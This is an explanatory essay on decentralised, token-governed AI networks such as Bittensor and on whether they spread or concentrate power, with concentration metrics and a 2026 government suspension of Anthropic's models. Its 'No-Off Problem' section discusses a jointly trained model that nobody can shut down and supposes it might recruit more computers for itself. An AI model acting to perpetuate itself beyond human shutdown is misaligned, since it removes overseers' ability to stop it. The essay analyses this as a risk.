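# Self-governing AI networks and the concentration of power

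## What a self-governing AI network is and how concentration is measured

A self-governing AI network is a set of AI models, agents and computers that many separate parties run under a shared protocol, meaning published technical rules that everyone's software follows. The network has its own procedure for making decisions and usually pays contributors in its own digital currency. No company owns the whole network, so a court, regulator or investor who wants it to change has nobody obvious to approach. Bittensor is a prominent example. In March 2026 it had 128 active sub-networks, each devoted to one kind of AI task, according to *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets* (2026).

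Supporters of self-governing AI networks object that a few large organisations dominate AI because they hold the data and the computing power. They want people and institutions to pool their own data and computing power without a central overseer. Singh, Lu and colleagues make this case in *A Perspective on Decentralizing AI*, a position paper from the MIT Media Lab. Critics doubt that such networks remove central control. They think control passes to whoever holds the most tokens or the keys to the software, and that outsiders then find it harder to see who that is. The two sides also use "power" and "decentralised" in different senses.

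### From computers to votes

A hypothetical network sells answers from language models. Some contributors rent out graphics processors, and others run a model and send back its answers. Many networks call these contributors miners, a term from Bitcoin.

The network keeps its accounts on a blockchain, which Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, compare to a public bulletin board. Anyone can read it, new entries go at the end, and a group of computers follows a fixed procedure to agree on their order. Every computer in that group repeats every calculation on the blockchain, which makes the record hard to falsify but expensive to use. The AI work therefore runs elsewhere, and the blockchain holds records like payments, stakes and votes.

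The network pays contributors in tokens, which here are tradable digital units recorded on a blockchain. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) takes this sense of the word from finance. In AI, "token" usually means a unit of text that a model reads or writes. The network's software issues new tokens on a schedule, and contributors can sell theirs for ordinary money.

Someone has to decide which contributors earned rewards, and no program can settle whether an answer to an open question is good. The network therefore polls its validators, participants who check or score others' work. Each validator's influence is proportional to its stake, the tokens locked in the network behind it. *Bittensor Protocol* (Lui and Sun, 2025) describes one rule for combining validators' scores. For each contributor, the software finds the highest score that validators with at least half of the stake support, and lowers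 any higher score to that level.

Suppose three validators hold 40%, 35% and 25% of the stake and give a contributor scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4. Only the first validator, with 40% of the stake, gave a score above 0.5, so its 0.9 counts as 0.5. The contributor's total is 0.40 × 0.5 + 0.35 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.475, and the contributor receives a share of the tokens set aside for such work in proportion to that total. The rule stops validators with a minority of the stake from inflating a friend's pay, but a score of 0.9 from a validator with 55% of the stake would count in full.

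Validators also earn new tokens, and they earn more if they have more stake and if their scores are close to the consensus. Holders who don't want to score anything can delegate by staking their tokens with a validator, who takes a commission and passes on the rest of the reward. *Does Delegation Deliver?* (2026) describes large delegators as kingmakers, because their choices determine which validators gain power. Exchanges, the firms where people buy and sell tokens, also stake their customers' deposits and choose the validator themselves.

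Stake or token holdings often carry votes on the rules as well. This voting usually happens through a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), a body whose members decide by token vote. A DAO carries out its rules partly through smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that run as written and that, in some cases, no one can change or stop. Pahari (2026), in *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, explains that a DAO's governance contract sets how token holders take part and how much voting power each has.

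Networks also differ in who can change the code. On Tezos and Polkadot, two blockchains that Allen and colleagues place at one end of the range, a successful vote triggers the change directly. On Bitcoin and Ethereum, votes can help people coordinate, but nothing enforces the result, so a change takes effect only if developers write it and operators install it. Many DAOs fall in between. They keep their funds in a multi-signature wallet, which pays out only when several trusted people sign, and they have a security council that can overturn a vote if it suspects fraud or capture (one party or a small group gaining lasting control of the rules or rewards). A handful of key holders can therefore overrule thousands of voters in these DAOs.

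Members who lose a vote can fork the network, which means copying its code or records and continuing under different rules. Copying software takes almost no effort, but it is hard to persuade contributors, customers and token buyers to move to the copy.

### Arrangements that look similar

An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes its parameters, the numbers that training produced, so that anyone can download and run it. This lets more people use the model but creates no shared governance of it, and the original developer alone decides what the next version will be. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) write in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that running such a model at scale still takes specialised chips, typically in large data centres, where a government can intervene.

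The same authors distinguish distributed training from decentralised training, which policy writers often confuse. They call GPT-4.5's training distributed because OpenAI used several data centres but coordinated the work itself. Training is decentralised only if a community supplies the computers and no central party coordinates them. A project doesn't meet that standard if a single server merges everyone's updates, or if a single organisation assigns the tasks and monitors the machines. In 2025, Kryś and colleagues knew of no training protocol that had become fully decentralised, though some projects named it as their goal. The definition of a self-governing network therefore describes a goal at least as much as an existing system.

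A multi-agent system that one firm runs is not a self-governing network, even if thousands of AI agents bargain, divide up tasks and check one another within it. The firm can switch them all off, and a judge can order it to do so. The classification depends on how many independent parties control the agents. Volunteer computing projects have many independent contributors but fall short for another reason. Folding@home gathered about 280,000 graphics processors at its peak for scientific calculation, but Singh and colleagues point out that projects like it lack strong ways to verify or reward the work.

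### Answering to courts and answering to money

Accountability here can be legal or economic, and an ordinary AI company faces both. Legal accountability means someone can sue, fine or give orders to a party responsible for the system. Economic accountability means someone can stop funding the system, buying from it or insuring it.

A self-governing network most clearly weakens the legal form. Allen and colleagues note that the operator of a conventional platform can suspend a misbehaving agent or reverse a fraudulent payment, while a decentralised network has no such party and its transactions are final. They ask who operates an agent that holds its own funds and pays for its own services, a question that remains legally unsettled. There may be no identifiable responsible party (an accountability gap), or the responsible party may be unable to change or stop the system (an incapacitation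 gap).

A self-governing AI network is still economically accountable, but less to its customers than a company is. Customers can leave, but the network pays contributors in new tokens, so it can run without many customers for as long as someone will buy those tokens. This gives token buyers much of the leverage that customers and lenders have over a company. Selling is a crude way to use that leverage, because a dissatisfied holder who sells also passes the votes to the buyer, who may like the network as it is.

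The comparison with companies also shouldn't overstate how accountable companies are. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) observe that other dangerous industries rely on mandatory standards, enforcement and liability to put pressure on those who could prevent harm. They judge that comparable mechanisms for AI in general are at an early stage or absent.

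### Three meanings of concentrated power

"Concentration of power" can refer to control inside the network, meaning how few parties it takes to set the rules or steer the rewards. Allen and colleagues use this sense when they informally define decentralisation as a state in which no single entity or small cluster has meaningful control over a system.

Concentration can also refer to the balance of power between the network and large developers or states. Kryś and colleagues report that decentralised AI projects aim to act as a counterweight to the hyperscalers, the companies with the largest computing fleets. A network might be run as a dictatorship and still provide that counterweight.

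The third meaning is the balance of power between AI systems and people. Saeri and colleagues cite an argument that power stays spread out today partly because economies, states and cultures need human labour, thinking and consent. As AI substitutes for these, people may lose checks on power such as withdrawing their labour or votes.

A network can improve one balance and worsen another. If a founder with 60% of the stake built a network that took a third of the market from the largest developer, AI users would have a real alternative, but one person would decide everything within it. If ten thousand people with equal stakes tired of voting and let AI agents vote for them, ownership would be as dispersed as possible, but people would no longer make the decisions. Allen and colleagues say this remedy for voter fatigue already has advocates. If most of the agents ran on the same model, they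 might well vote alike.

In late 2025, Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts about 24 AI risks in a Delphi study, in which panel members give anonymous ratings over several rounds and can revise them after seeing one another's reasons. Power centralisation had the fourth-highest mean severity, at 3.47 out of 5, and the highest was 3.49. The panel's mean probability that it would cause catastrophic harm by 2030 was 18.0% (95% confidence interval 12.1 to 24.8) if organisations and governments carried on as usual, and 11% if they took pragmatic measures. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or authoritarian lock-in. When asked for their three greatest concerns, 23.5% of the experts included power centralisation, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%.

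As noted in the study, these figures are averages of belief, not measured frequencies. The study's definition covered AI-driven concentration of power and resources in certain groups, especially those that own or have access to powerful systems, along with unfair distribution of the benefits. That definition fits the worry about large developers and states much better than it fits a lopsided token vote, so the 18% is not an estimate of the danger from token networks.

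### Measuring control inside a network

Researchers mostly use three numbers to describe how unevenly participants hold stake. The Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income and wealth, compares every holder with every other:

$$G=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}|x_i-x_j|}{2n^2\bar{x}}$$

Here $x_i$ is the amount that holder $i$ has, $n$ is the number of holders, and $\bar{x}$ is the average amount. The value is 0 when all holders have the same amount and close to 1 when one holder among many has everything.

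The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) is the sum of squared shares:

$$\mathrm{HHI}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}s_i^2$$

The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index equals the chance that two tokens drawn at random, with the first put back before the second draw, have the same owner. The index squares each owner's share, so large holders count for far more than small ones. Competition authorities write shares as percentages, so their scale runs to 10,000 instead of 1. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* page classifies markets between 1,000 and 1,800 points as moderately concentrated and those above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

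The majority coalition is the smallest group of holders who together have more than half the votes or stake. In 2017, Srinivasan and Lee's *Quantifying Decentralization* proposed a measure based on the size of such a group, the "Nakamoto coefficient", because a Gini coefficient doesn't show how many parties someone would have to win over or bribe to take control.

In another example, a network has 100 wallets, which are accounts that hold tokens. One wallet has 40% of the stake, two have 6% each, and the other 97 share the remaining 48% equally, about 0.49% each. The HHI is 0.40² + 2 × 0.06² + 97 × 0.0049² ≈ 0.17, nearly all of it from the largest wallet. The Gini coefficient is about 0.50. The three largest wallets together have 52%, so the majority coalition is three. The table adds some variations.

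| Who holds the stake | Gini | HHI | Majority coalition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 wallets: 40%, 6%, 6%, and 97 sharing 48% | 0.50 | 0.17 | 3 |
| 100 wallets with equal shares | 0 | 0.01 | 51 |
| The first case plus 900 empty wallets | 0.95 | 0.17 | 3 |
| The first case, with one person behind the three largest wallets | 0.51 | 0.27 | 1 |
| One holder with everything | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The Gini coefficient measures control poorly. It rises sharply when someone opens 900 empty wallets, which changes nothing about control, and barely changes when one person turns out to own a majority. It is zero for a single owner, the same as for perfect equality. *Are Crypto Ecosystems (De)centralizing?* (2025) makes that last point and concludes that the coefficient measures inequality, not decentralisation. The HHI does better, but its official bands suit markets more than votes. The first case scores roughly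 1,700 points, which is only "moderately concentrated", although three wallets can outvote the other 97.

All three measures are less reliable because a wallet doesn't always correspond to one person. Fábrega, Zhao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Voting-Bloc Entropy* that someone with 51% of the tokens can spread them over many addresses and look like many holders. Conversely, an exchange's wallet may hold the tokens of thousands of customers who have no say in how the exchange uses them. In *SoK*, a review of the measurement literature, Ovezik, Karakostas and colleagues (2025) therefore group addresses by their real owner where they can. They also found that minor choices, such as where to cut off tiny balances, change the results enough for a researcher to manipulate them.

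Even a correct list of owners can overstate how many people it takes to win a vote. Fábrega and colleagues give an example in which half the tokens go unvoted and voters outside the largest holders favour a proposal by two to one. Large holders with 12.6% of all tokens can then defeat it. The other voters' 37.4% splits into about 24.9% for and 12.5% against, so the large holders' votes bring the total against to about 25.1%.

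Control does not always depend on holding tokens. For each part of a system, including its miners, developers and software, Srinivasan and Lee counted the fewest parties needed to control it, and they used the smallest count as the measure for the whole system. In their 2017 data, 76% of Ethereum's machines ran a single program, geth, and two developers had made more than half of the recorded changes to it.

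## The case that these networks disperse power

Defenders of self-governing AI networks include cryptocurrency investors, AI researchers and policy analysts, and they favour different designs. Taken together, their texts make the following argument:

1. A few parties hold most of the power over AI, because they own the weights of the best models, the computers that run them and the means of access.
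2. Anyone who can compel one of those parties can take over its power.
3. If no one can change a network's rules alone, the network has no single point to capture.
4. Anyone can join the network and earn tokens, so outsiders can help build the AI and own a share of it.
5. Members can leave or fork, so whoever leads the network has to keep treating them well.

Supporters conclude that these networks disperse power over AI.

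### Why supporters think too few people control AI

In *BitTensor*, the white paper behind the Bittensor network, Rao, Steeves and colleagues (2020) trace the problem to how the field rewards AI. Researchers compete on benchmarks that only large models win, so independent engineers can't sell their work and a few large corporations end up controlling access to the best systems. In slides published by the Oklahoma Senate, Bittensor (2023) compared OpenAI to AOL, which charged a monthly fee for internet access in the 1990s. The slides present Bittensor as a version of TCP/IP, the open rules by which computers exchange data on the internet, with a token added. The token weakens the comparison, because early adopters of TCP/IP didn't gain votes over the internet.

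In *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (2024), Alexander Long imagines schools full of AI tutors that run on a handful of models. Pupils would ask the tutors to explain integration by parts, but also whether oligopolies are bad. A few companies, which keep their training data and methods secret, would shape the answers.

### The withdrawal of Anthropic's models

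Supporters' best example of one party taking over another's power is an order the US government gave Anthropic in June 2026. On 12 June, three days after releasing its Fable 5 model to the public, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter cited national security and ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from Fable 5 and the more restricted Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone that evening.

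Rozenshtein (2026) points out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the United States had never before enforced export controls on access to an AI model. He thinks the department probably used a type of letter that imposes a licence requirement immediately, without public consultation. He also doubts that using a model remotely counts as an "export" under the regulations.

David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that could make a cyber weapon work. He said Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the method had turned up a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find.

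The government relented in stages. In late June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, Tech Policy Press reported. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Under the terms described in the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity, and only approved US organisations could use Mythos 5. The two sides negotiated all this in private.

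OpenAI had meanwhile limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, argues that these steps amount to licensing, although the president's executive order of 2 June disclaimed any such requirement. In October, the government still hadn't published its framework for reviewing models, and Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) noted that outsiders didn't know which models it covered.

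This is why supporters count distance from outside authority as a strength. Within three weeks, the government, which had built no model of its own, had a say in who could use two of the most capable models in the world and in how their developer would handle later ones. Long had made the general point in 2024 that governments can regulate the AI developers on their own territory, but most users live elsewhere and never chose those governments. He wants smaller countries to contribute computers to a shared model and own part of it, so that they don't depend on a foreign company and whoever can give that company orders.

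### Who used the episode, and what they stood to gain

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, founded SingularityNET, an online marketplace for AI services with its own token. The day after the order, Goertzel (2026) wrote in *The Anthropic Fable Farce* that the withdrawal was close to a controlled demonstration that nobody can effectively lock down advanced AI. He wrote that only open and decentralised AI offers a kind of safety that survives in practice. The episode only partly supports him, because the government did lock down both models within hours but failed to restrict comparable abilities in other companies' models.

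Jake Brukhman, founder of the crypto investment firm CoinFund, also responded that day, writing that AI models are a centralising force and a major target for government control, crypto.news reported. Galaxy (2026), a firm that trades and manages digital assets, told clients on 15 June that tokens linked to decentralised training had risen after Anthropic's announcement. Galaxy attributed most of the rise to speculators and disclosed that it might hold some of these assets.

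Other prominent advocates also have a financial interest in these networks. Barry Silbert's Digital Currency Group was one of three investment firms that had bought hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of Bittensor's token by April 2024, according to Fortune (2024). Silbert also founded Yuma, which builds on Bittensor and sells validator and asset-management services for it. In a June 2026 podcast that Fintech Blueprint summarised, Yuma's representative discussed the concentration of AI in OpenAI and Anthropic as a systemic risk. Grayscale, another firm that Silbert launched, has applied to offer a Bittensor investment trust, and its *Bittensor on the Eve of the First Halving* tells investors that the need for decentralised alternatives is growing. Long works for Pluralis, which is developing the kind of network he recommends.

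This doesn't make the argument wrong, but it gives these advocates a reason to present token networks as the natural remedy when others exist. Galaxy concedes that the first protection against losing access is an open-weight model, which requires no crypto. Customers soon had more open-weight models to choose from. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) reports that the Chinese company Z.ai released its GLM-5.2 model the day after the order and promised access without borders. Rio de Janeiro's city government published an open model a day later.

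Long answers that free models won't last. Training costs hundreds of millions of dollars or more, and he expects companies to stop giving away the results once they no longer need to attract developers. Rio's model partly supports his view, because the city built it on Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and so relies on Alibaba for future versions. But money could also come from sources other than companies and tokens. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski draws on the same history of the internet as Bittensor's slides, but he proposes a research commons funded by governments, philanthropists and companies.

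The legal critics of the order wanted a different remedy. Rozenshtein, the Atlantic Council and the Center for American Progress all asked Congress to set rules for restricting a model. Anthropic itself said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process. These critics objected to how the government had used its power, whereas supporters of self-governing networks object to anyone having that power.

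### Letting outsiders own a share

Rao and colleagues proposed that participants score one another's models and that the software issue new stake to those with high scores. The obvious weakness is that a group of friends, which they call a cabal, can give one another top marks. Their solution multiplies each participant's score by a measure of trust, which rises steeply once holders of more than half the stake trust that participant. In their simulation, a group with a share $p$ of the stake has trust

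$$T=\frac{1}{1+e^{-10(p-0.5)}}$$

and receives new stake in proportion to $p \times T$. Suppose honest participants hold 51% and the cabal 49%. Trust is then about 0.525 for the honest group and 0.475 for the cabal, so the cabal receives 46.5% of the new stake, slightly less than its existing share. Each round adds 10% to the total stake. The cabal falls to 48.8% after one round and to about 0.01% after a hundred.

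However, the formula strengthens whichever group has the majority. If the cabal starts with 51%, the honest group dwindles in exactly the same way. Rao and colleagues assume that the honest group has the majority. Bittensor's later scoring rule, which cuts scores down to what half the stake supports, relies on the same assumption.

Long proposes that people supply computing power to train a model together and receive ownership in the form of credentials, in proportion to what they supplied. Anyone who wants to use the finished model would need credentials, so contributors could use theirs or sell them. Long expects such rewards to attract enormous resources, and his evidence is Bitcoin. Its miners drew about 17 gigawatts on average in 2022, while the 350,000 advanced chips that Meta planned to have by the end of 2024 would draw 0.24 gigawatts. The comparison shows that people will buy a great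 deal of hardware to earn cryptocurrency. It is much weaker evidence about training, which requires machines to communicate with each other in a way that Bitcoin mining hardly does.

Open entry also admits the parties that supporters want to counterbalance. Long notes that large data centres could join the training and acquire ownership, and he accepts that contributors with more computing power would have more influence. If a technology company supplied 60% of the computing power, it would own 60% of the credentials. Small contributors would still have a share and a public record of the training data, which they don't get from a company's model today. But how much a share is worth depends on the network's rules. Lui and Sun found that on Bittensor, stake strongly predicts earnings, while good performance earns little.

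### Leaving as a form of discipline

Suppose a contributor earns $100 a month on a network whose leaders have begun to favour their friends. A fork would pay only $80, because most customers have stayed behind, and moving would cost the equivalent of $5 a month. The contributor gains by leaving only if the leaders cut the pay below $75. The threat of exit limits what leaders can take, but here they can still take up to a quarter of the contributor's income. If everyone moved together, the fork could pay the full $100, and the contributor would gain by leaving once pay fell below $95, but someone would have to organise the move. Exit is therefore a stronger check in a small network with close competitors than in one that already dominates its market. The record of existing networks would show how often members fork and with what success.

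Dissenters can copy an AI network's code for free, but unlike users of ordinary software, they also need the model. Rao and colleagues suggested distillation, which means training a smaller model to imitate the network's answers. A member could then disconnect and use the smaller model offline.

Long wants to make copying a model practically impossible. In his design the network splits the weights among many computers, and extracting a usable copy must take more computing power than training the model again from scratch. He wants this partly to protect contributors, whose credentials would become worthless if anyone could run a copy more cheaply in an ordinary data centre, and partly to stop people from taking the model and stripping out its safeguards. But dissenters who left such a network would have the code without the model, and would have to pay to train it again. The same protection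 that gives outsiders something worth owning therefore removes most of their power to leave with it. If the model were easy to copy, members could leave freely, but Long would expect few people to pay for training it.

### A model that nobody can stop

According to Galaxy, one advantage of Pluralis's design is that no party could alter or revoke a finished model. Long calls the same property the "No-Off Problem" and considers it the main risk of his own proposal. A few people can cut the power to a company's data centre, but a jointly trained model keeps running as long as enough computers stay online to hold it. Stopping it would require participants to withdraw at nearly the same time. Those who stayed would keep earning, and newcomers would have a reason to replace those who left. Long adds that a model able to influence people might recruit more computers for itself.

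He sees one possible way to stop training in an emergency. If the network only spot-checks contributions and confiscates a deposit from anyone it catches cheating, outsiders could spend a great deal of money joining and submitting bad updates until the training failed. Inexpensive, near-perfect checking would remove that option and might leave only physical disruption of communications. The sabotage would also have to happen during training, so it could not stop a model that turned out to be dangerous afterwards.

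Long still concludes that his networks would reduce overall risk, because outsiders could inspect the training and many participants would have to agree to changes. Inspection would help people find problems, and requiring agreement would help prevent harmful changes. Neither helps much if the participants profit from a model that harms other people.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, shares the fear of an AI monopoly but is open to a way of halting AI systems. In his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*, he argued for speeding up technologies that favour defence over attack and don't depend on a central authority. He called this approach "d/acc", where the "d" stands for "defensive" and "decentralised", among other words. A jointly trained model could easily be decentralised without being defensive. In a 2025 follow-up, Buterin suggested that if liability rules proved too weak, industrial-scale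 AI chips could require weekly signatures from three international bodies to keep running. The signatures would cover all the chips or none, so nobody could use them to shut down a single disfavoured company. On this view, power can stay dispersed even if outsiders can stop an AI system, as long as no government or company can do so alone.

### From no owner to no ruling group

Most of the premises are empirical. The June episode is good evidence that a government can take over a company's power, and the cost of advanced models makes it plausible that few parties hold that power to begin with. Networks differ in whether outsiders gain a meaningful share and whether the threat of leaving restrains anyone.

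In October 2026, the Decentralization Research Center published *Alternatives to Concentrated AI*, a broader study for policymakers, funders and builders. Samuel Vance-Law and Kyle Bligen interviewed 36 people who build or study alternatives and mapped nearly thirty working systems, institutions and standards. They also included case studies of OpenMined, the Ethereum Foundation and Civic AI, written by the builders. Vance-Law and Bligen conclude that AI development need not end in concentration, except in chip manufacturing and the largest training runs. Their method is suited to showing that alternatives exist, but less suited to finding out who controls them, since people rarely volunteer that they dominate their own project.

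The argument also has a gap that more evidence for its five premises wouldn't close. Suppose five parties each hold 20% of a network's votes. None of them can change the rules alone, so the network has no single owner, but any three together can change whatever they like. To conclude that no small group is in control, supporters need the further premise that no small group holds, or could easily assemble, enough votes, keys or control of the code to set the rules. Rao and colleagues assume part of this premise when they give honest participants the majority. In *Counterweights and Complementarities*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) favour blockchain as a counterweight to concentrated AI, but concede that using one doesn't guarantee decentralisation and that much depends on its design and governance.

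Even with that premise, a network would disperse power over AI in general only if people could use it instead of the largest developers. Supporters could make the weaker claim that a network controlled by a small group still gives users one more independent supplier. Such a supplier would have been of some use to Anthropic's customers on 12 June, but this is an argument for competition, and an ordinary company in another country could serve as one too.

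## The case that these networks concentrate power and hide who holds it

Critics of self-governing networks think a small group usually can collect enough votes, keys or control of the code to set the rules. They see this as a normal result of token voting, even when the founders mean well. Most of them studied cryptocurrencies and online finance, but AI networks use the same tokens, stakes and votes. At its strongest, their case rests on five premises:

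1. Votes follow tokens and tokens are for sale, so anyone with enough money can buy influence.
2. Influence grows, because the network pays new tokens to people who already hold and stake them.
3. Most members don't vote, so a minority of the tokens can decide the result.
4. The people who write the code decide what members vote on, and sometimes they act without a vote.
5. No outside body can force those in charge to reveal themselves or correct what they have done.

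Critics conclude that power in these networks collects in a few hands, and that outsiders can't tell whose.

### Buying influence and earning more of it

In a token vote, unlike a general election, people can buy extra votes. Someone who buys a tenth of the tokens gets a tenth of the votes, and the other members have no say in the sale. Halaburda (2025), in *The hidden danger of re-centralization in blockchain platforms*, gives the example of Steem, a social media network that runs on a blockchain. The entrepreneur Justin Sun used a large holding of its tokens to take control of its decisions. His opponents left to start a copy called Hive, but this didn't undo his takeover of Steem.

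Founders often get coins without buying them. Many blockchains give a substantial share of their first coins to insiders, according to *DeFi risks and the decentralisation illusion* (2021), an article from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks.

Staking can then increase an insider's share. Suppose a founder holds 20 of a network's 100 tokens and stakes them all, while everyone else stakes half of the remaining 80. The staked total is 60, and the founder has a third of it. If the network pays 10 new tokens to stakers, the founder receives 3.33 of them and now holds 23.33 of 110 tokens, or about 21.2%. More generally, if the founder has a share $f$ of all tokens and the others stake a fraction $s$ of theirs, the founder's share of the new tokens is

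$$r=\frac{f}{f+s(1-f)}$$

This is larger than $f$ whenever the others stake less than all their tokens. If the network adds 10% to the supply each round and everyone keeps staking the same fraction of their tokens, the founder has more than half of the staked tokens after 10 rounds and more than half of all tokens after 21. If everyone stakes all their tokens, the founder receives 2 of the 10 new tokens and stays at 20%. Proportional rewards therefore preserve the original inequality at best.

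Small holders have good reasons not to stake everything. Some need their tokens to pay for the network's services, and others want to be able to sell quickly. The BIS adds that the cost of running a validator is mostly fixed. If that cost is $1,000 a year and stake earns 10%, a holder with $5,000 loses $500 by running a validator, while a holder with $500,000 gains $49,000. The small holder can delegate to the large one instead, but pays a commission, so their stake grows more slowly.

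The founder's share can also fall, most obviously if the founder sells tokens to pay for development. But the reward rule doesn't cause this, and the buyer may be another large holder.

### Why the rules can't simply favour small holders

Kwon, Liu and colleagues (2019) explain in *Impossibility of Full Decentralization in Permissionless Blockchains* why paying small holders at a higher rate until they catch up fails on a blockchain that anyone can join without proving who they are.

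Their definition of decentralisation has two parts. At least $m$ participants must run their own nodes, the computers that maintain the shared record. The richest of these participants must also control no more than $1+\varepsilon$ times as much as the participant at a chosen percentile $\delta$. With a large $m$, and with $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ at zero, many people run nodes and all have equal power. A reward scheme is sure to get there if it meets four conditions:

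- At least $m$ nodes make a profit.
- People don't earn more by pooling their resources under fewer operators.
- Nobody earns more by running several nodes instead of one.
- The gap between rich and poor nodes closes over time.

A network could try to close the gap by paying in proportion to the square root of each node's stake, so that a node with 100 tokens would earn 10 times as much as a node with one token, instead of 100 times. Relative to its size, the small node would grow ten times faster. But the owner of the 100 tokens could split them among 100 nodes and again earn 100 times as much as the small holder. The network could respond by cutting everyone's pay as the number of nodes rises. Splitting would no longer be worthwhile, but separate people would then gain by combining their tokens under one operator, and few would run their own nodes.

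Kwon and colleagues prove that only one kind of rule lets every node make a profit and removes both temptations:

$$U_i=F\Big(\sum_j \alpha_j\Big)\cdot\alpha_i$$

Here $U_i$ is node $i$'s expected profit per period, $\alpha_i$ is its stake or computing power, and $F$ depends only on the total across all nodes. Every token therefore earns the same on average, as in the example where everyone stakes and the founder stays at 20%.

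Kwon and colleagues calculated how likely poor nodes are to catch up through luck, by winning rewards more often than expected. In one case, the poorer participant starts with a ten-thousandth of the richest participant's resources, and nobody can gain more per period than a tenth of what the richest started with. The chance that the two ever become equal is less than about 1 in 100,000. The gap was even wider in one real Bitcoin mining pool, where the median miner had about one sixteen-thousandth of the largest miner's computing power.

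These blockchains lack a "Sybil cost", an extra charge for one person who runs several nodes compared with several people who run one each. A flat registration fee for each node doesn't create one, because one person with ten nodes would pay the same total as ten people with one each. To charge the one person more, the network has to know which nodes belong to the same person. A trusted authority could check identities, but these blockchains are designed to avoid relying on one. Kwon and colleagues knew of no open blockchain that had solved this without such an authority, and they left it as an open problem.

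The result is narrower than the paper's title suggests. The probability of equality is close to zero rather than zero, and a network can avoid capture without equality. If the richest holder has 3% of the votes and thousands of others have less, the network is very unequal, but a majority still requires at least 17 holders. The model also assumes that rewards depend on resources. An AI network could pay for good work instead, which would let a skilled newcomer catch up. However, validators judge the work, and their influence depends on their stake, which may be why stake predicts earnings on Bittensor so much better than performance does.

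### Members who leave the decisions to others

A member with 0.01% of the tokens has almost no chance of changing a vote's result but has to read the proposal to vote sensibly, so most such members reasonably don't vote. That is how large holders with 12.6% of the tokens could defeat a popular proposal in the example from Fábrega and colleagues.

Delegation lets busy members take part without reading anything, but it gives their votes to someone else. Kwon and colleagues distinguish between what people own and their "effective power", meaning the total resources of the nodes they run. In a mining pool, the workers own the machines and the operator has all the effective power. The same can happen in a staking network. Suppose a thousand people each own 0.1% of the tokens, and 600 of them pick the validator with the lowest commission. Ownership is equal, but one validator has 60% of the effective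 power. The 600 can move their stake if the validator misbehaves, but they delegated because they didn't want to follow the network closely.

The sociologist Robert Michels described something similar in *Political Parties* (1911). He studied European socialist parties, especially the German Social Democrats, because they believed in equality and should have been the least likely to develop a ruling class. He found that a large party can't decide everything in meetings of its members, so it appoints officials. The officials learn how the party works, run its newspapers and control its money. Ordinary members come to depend on them, and the officials eventually use these advantages to keep their positions. Michels thought this happened in every large organisation and called it the "iron law of oligarchy".

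The iron law of oligarchy has at least one exception. *Union Democracy* (1956), by Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman, describes an American printers' union in which two organised parties regularly competed for office and replaced each other. Giving everyone a vote doesn't create an organised opposition, and the union's example suggests that a network needs one, with members who understand the software and have the time to challenge the network's leaders.

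In *The Tyranny of Structurelessness*, an essay from the early 1970s, the American feminist writer Jo Freeman described women's liberation groups that rejected formal leadership. Friends discussed matters outside the meetings and arrived with their minds made up. Other members couldn't tell how the group had reached its decisions, and they couldn't remove the leaders because officially there weren't any. Freeman wanted groups to give tasks to named people, make them answer to the members and rotate the positions.

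Token networks do have formal rules, often much more detailed than Freeman's groups would have accepted. Her argument applies best to what the rules leave out, such as who discusses a proposal before it reaches a vote and whose opinion the developers ask for. Cosmos Institute's *When Decentralization Fails* argues that the people who attend participatory meetings are usually activists, academics and professionals, and that plans to let communities govern AI include no way to stop an organised minority from taking over. A network's discussion forum probably attracts an equally unrepresentative group, including people with a lot of tokens at stake.

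### Who decides what the code does

Members can approve or reject a proposal, but the people who write it choose the options. If developers offer a choice between paying contributors 35% of new tokens and keeping the present 40%, members who want 45% can't vote for it. They could write their own version, but a few core developers usually control changes to the official copy of the software.

In *Deconstructing 'Decentralization'* (2019), the legal scholar Angela Walch argues that emergencies show who has power in a blockchain. On 17 September 2018, when all the bitcoins in existence were worth more than $108 billion, five Bitcoin developers learned of a flaw that attackers could use to disrupt the network. They told four others, one of whom realised that the flaw also let people create bitcoins beyond the fixed limit of 21 million. At most 11 people knew this. They announced only the less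 serious problem, urged miners to install a patch that fixed both, and told the public the rest three days later. One large mining pool installed the patch within 20 minutes of hearing from them.

Walch points out that fewer than a dozen people could make this decision for everyone else. She doesn't blame the developers, and an immediate announcement might well have helped thieves. But she suggests that a system isn't decentralised if some participants have to keep secrets from others.

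Ethereum's developers made a more controversial decision in 2016, after a hacker took about $50 million worth of its currency from an investment project called The DAO. They decided to treat this as theft and wrote new software to reverse it. Few people voted in a poll beforehand, but the developers went ahead. Much of the network switched to the new software, while a smaller group kept the old record under the name Ethereum Classic.

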